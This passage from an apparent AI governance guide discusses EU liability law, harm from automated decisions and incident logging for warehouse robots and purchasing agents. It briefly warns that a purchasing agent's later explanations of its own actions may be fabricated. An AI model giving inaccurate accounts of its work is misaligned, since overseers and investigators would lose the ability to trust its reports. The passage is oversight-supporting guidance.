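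For physical injuries, the case for relying on general liability law instead of a separate AI liability law is fairly strong once the general law covers software and helps people prove a defect, as the new EU directive does. Approving a robot before sale is different, because existing methods can't show how often a large neural network will fail to detect a person. Specific requirements for training data and testing could help with approval, whether they are in an AI law or a machinery law.

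General safety law also does little for people harmed by a decision. A shopper wrongly accused of theft can claim under the Product Liability Directive only if a defective product caused a harm the directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological damage. Privacy, consumer or discrimination law may help, as the Rite Aid case showed, but the shopper may never learn that software was involved. Rules that require notice and human review address that problem.

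### The incident record

The firm should keep five kinds of record so that, after an accident, investigators can reconstruct what the system detected, which action it selected and who could have stopped it.

| Record | What to save | What it could show about the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of every model, safety program and setting, with the time of each change | Whether the robot was running Monday's update |
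| Sensor data | Camera images, distances, joint positions, motor currents and load | When the robot could first detect the worker, and whether the tote was too heavy |
| Commands | The instruction, the model's planned movements and what the motors actually did | Whether the model leaned too far or the balancing software failed |
| Limits triggered | Each alarm, speed reduction and stop, with the threshold in force | Whether the stop command came on time |
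| Human actions | Approvals, overrides, remote commands, prompts to the agent and attempts to help | Whether anyone retested the robot or ignored a warning |

For a purchasing agent, the equivalent of sensor data would be the supplier's messages, stock records and forecasts, and the equivalent of commands would be the agent's offers and acceptances. The firm should save the original messages, because any explanation the agent generates later may be fabricated.

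Reports of AI incidents can easily leave out what people did. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the dismissal to the AI in its headline, though its AI-generated text adds that people took part in the final decision. The entry omits the messages in which staff prompted Luna, the AI manager, and anyone judging who made the decision would need them.

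All the devices should use the same clock. If the camera's clock is two seconds ahead of the safety controller's, a stop that came on time could look late. A robot can overwrite ordinary video after a few days to save space and protect workers' privacy, but it should automatically save at least the minute before and after a fall, an emergency stop or a staff report. The system should send a copy to storage that the maker and the site can both read but neither can alter.

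The firm also has to keep incident records long enough to defend itself against claims. The Machinery Regulation's safety annex requires a log of safety software versions and interventions for five years, but only one year of data on the safety decisions of self-evolving systems. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to begin a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who may be liable, and the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. A firm that deletes everything after a year could lose evidence it needs, so it should keep incident files until the ten years have passed and any claim has ended.

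Once a month, a manager could pick an ordinary robot stop and ask staff to reconstruct it from the records. If they can't work out within a day which software was running, why the robot stopped and who restarted it, the firm should fix the logging before it has to investigate an injury.
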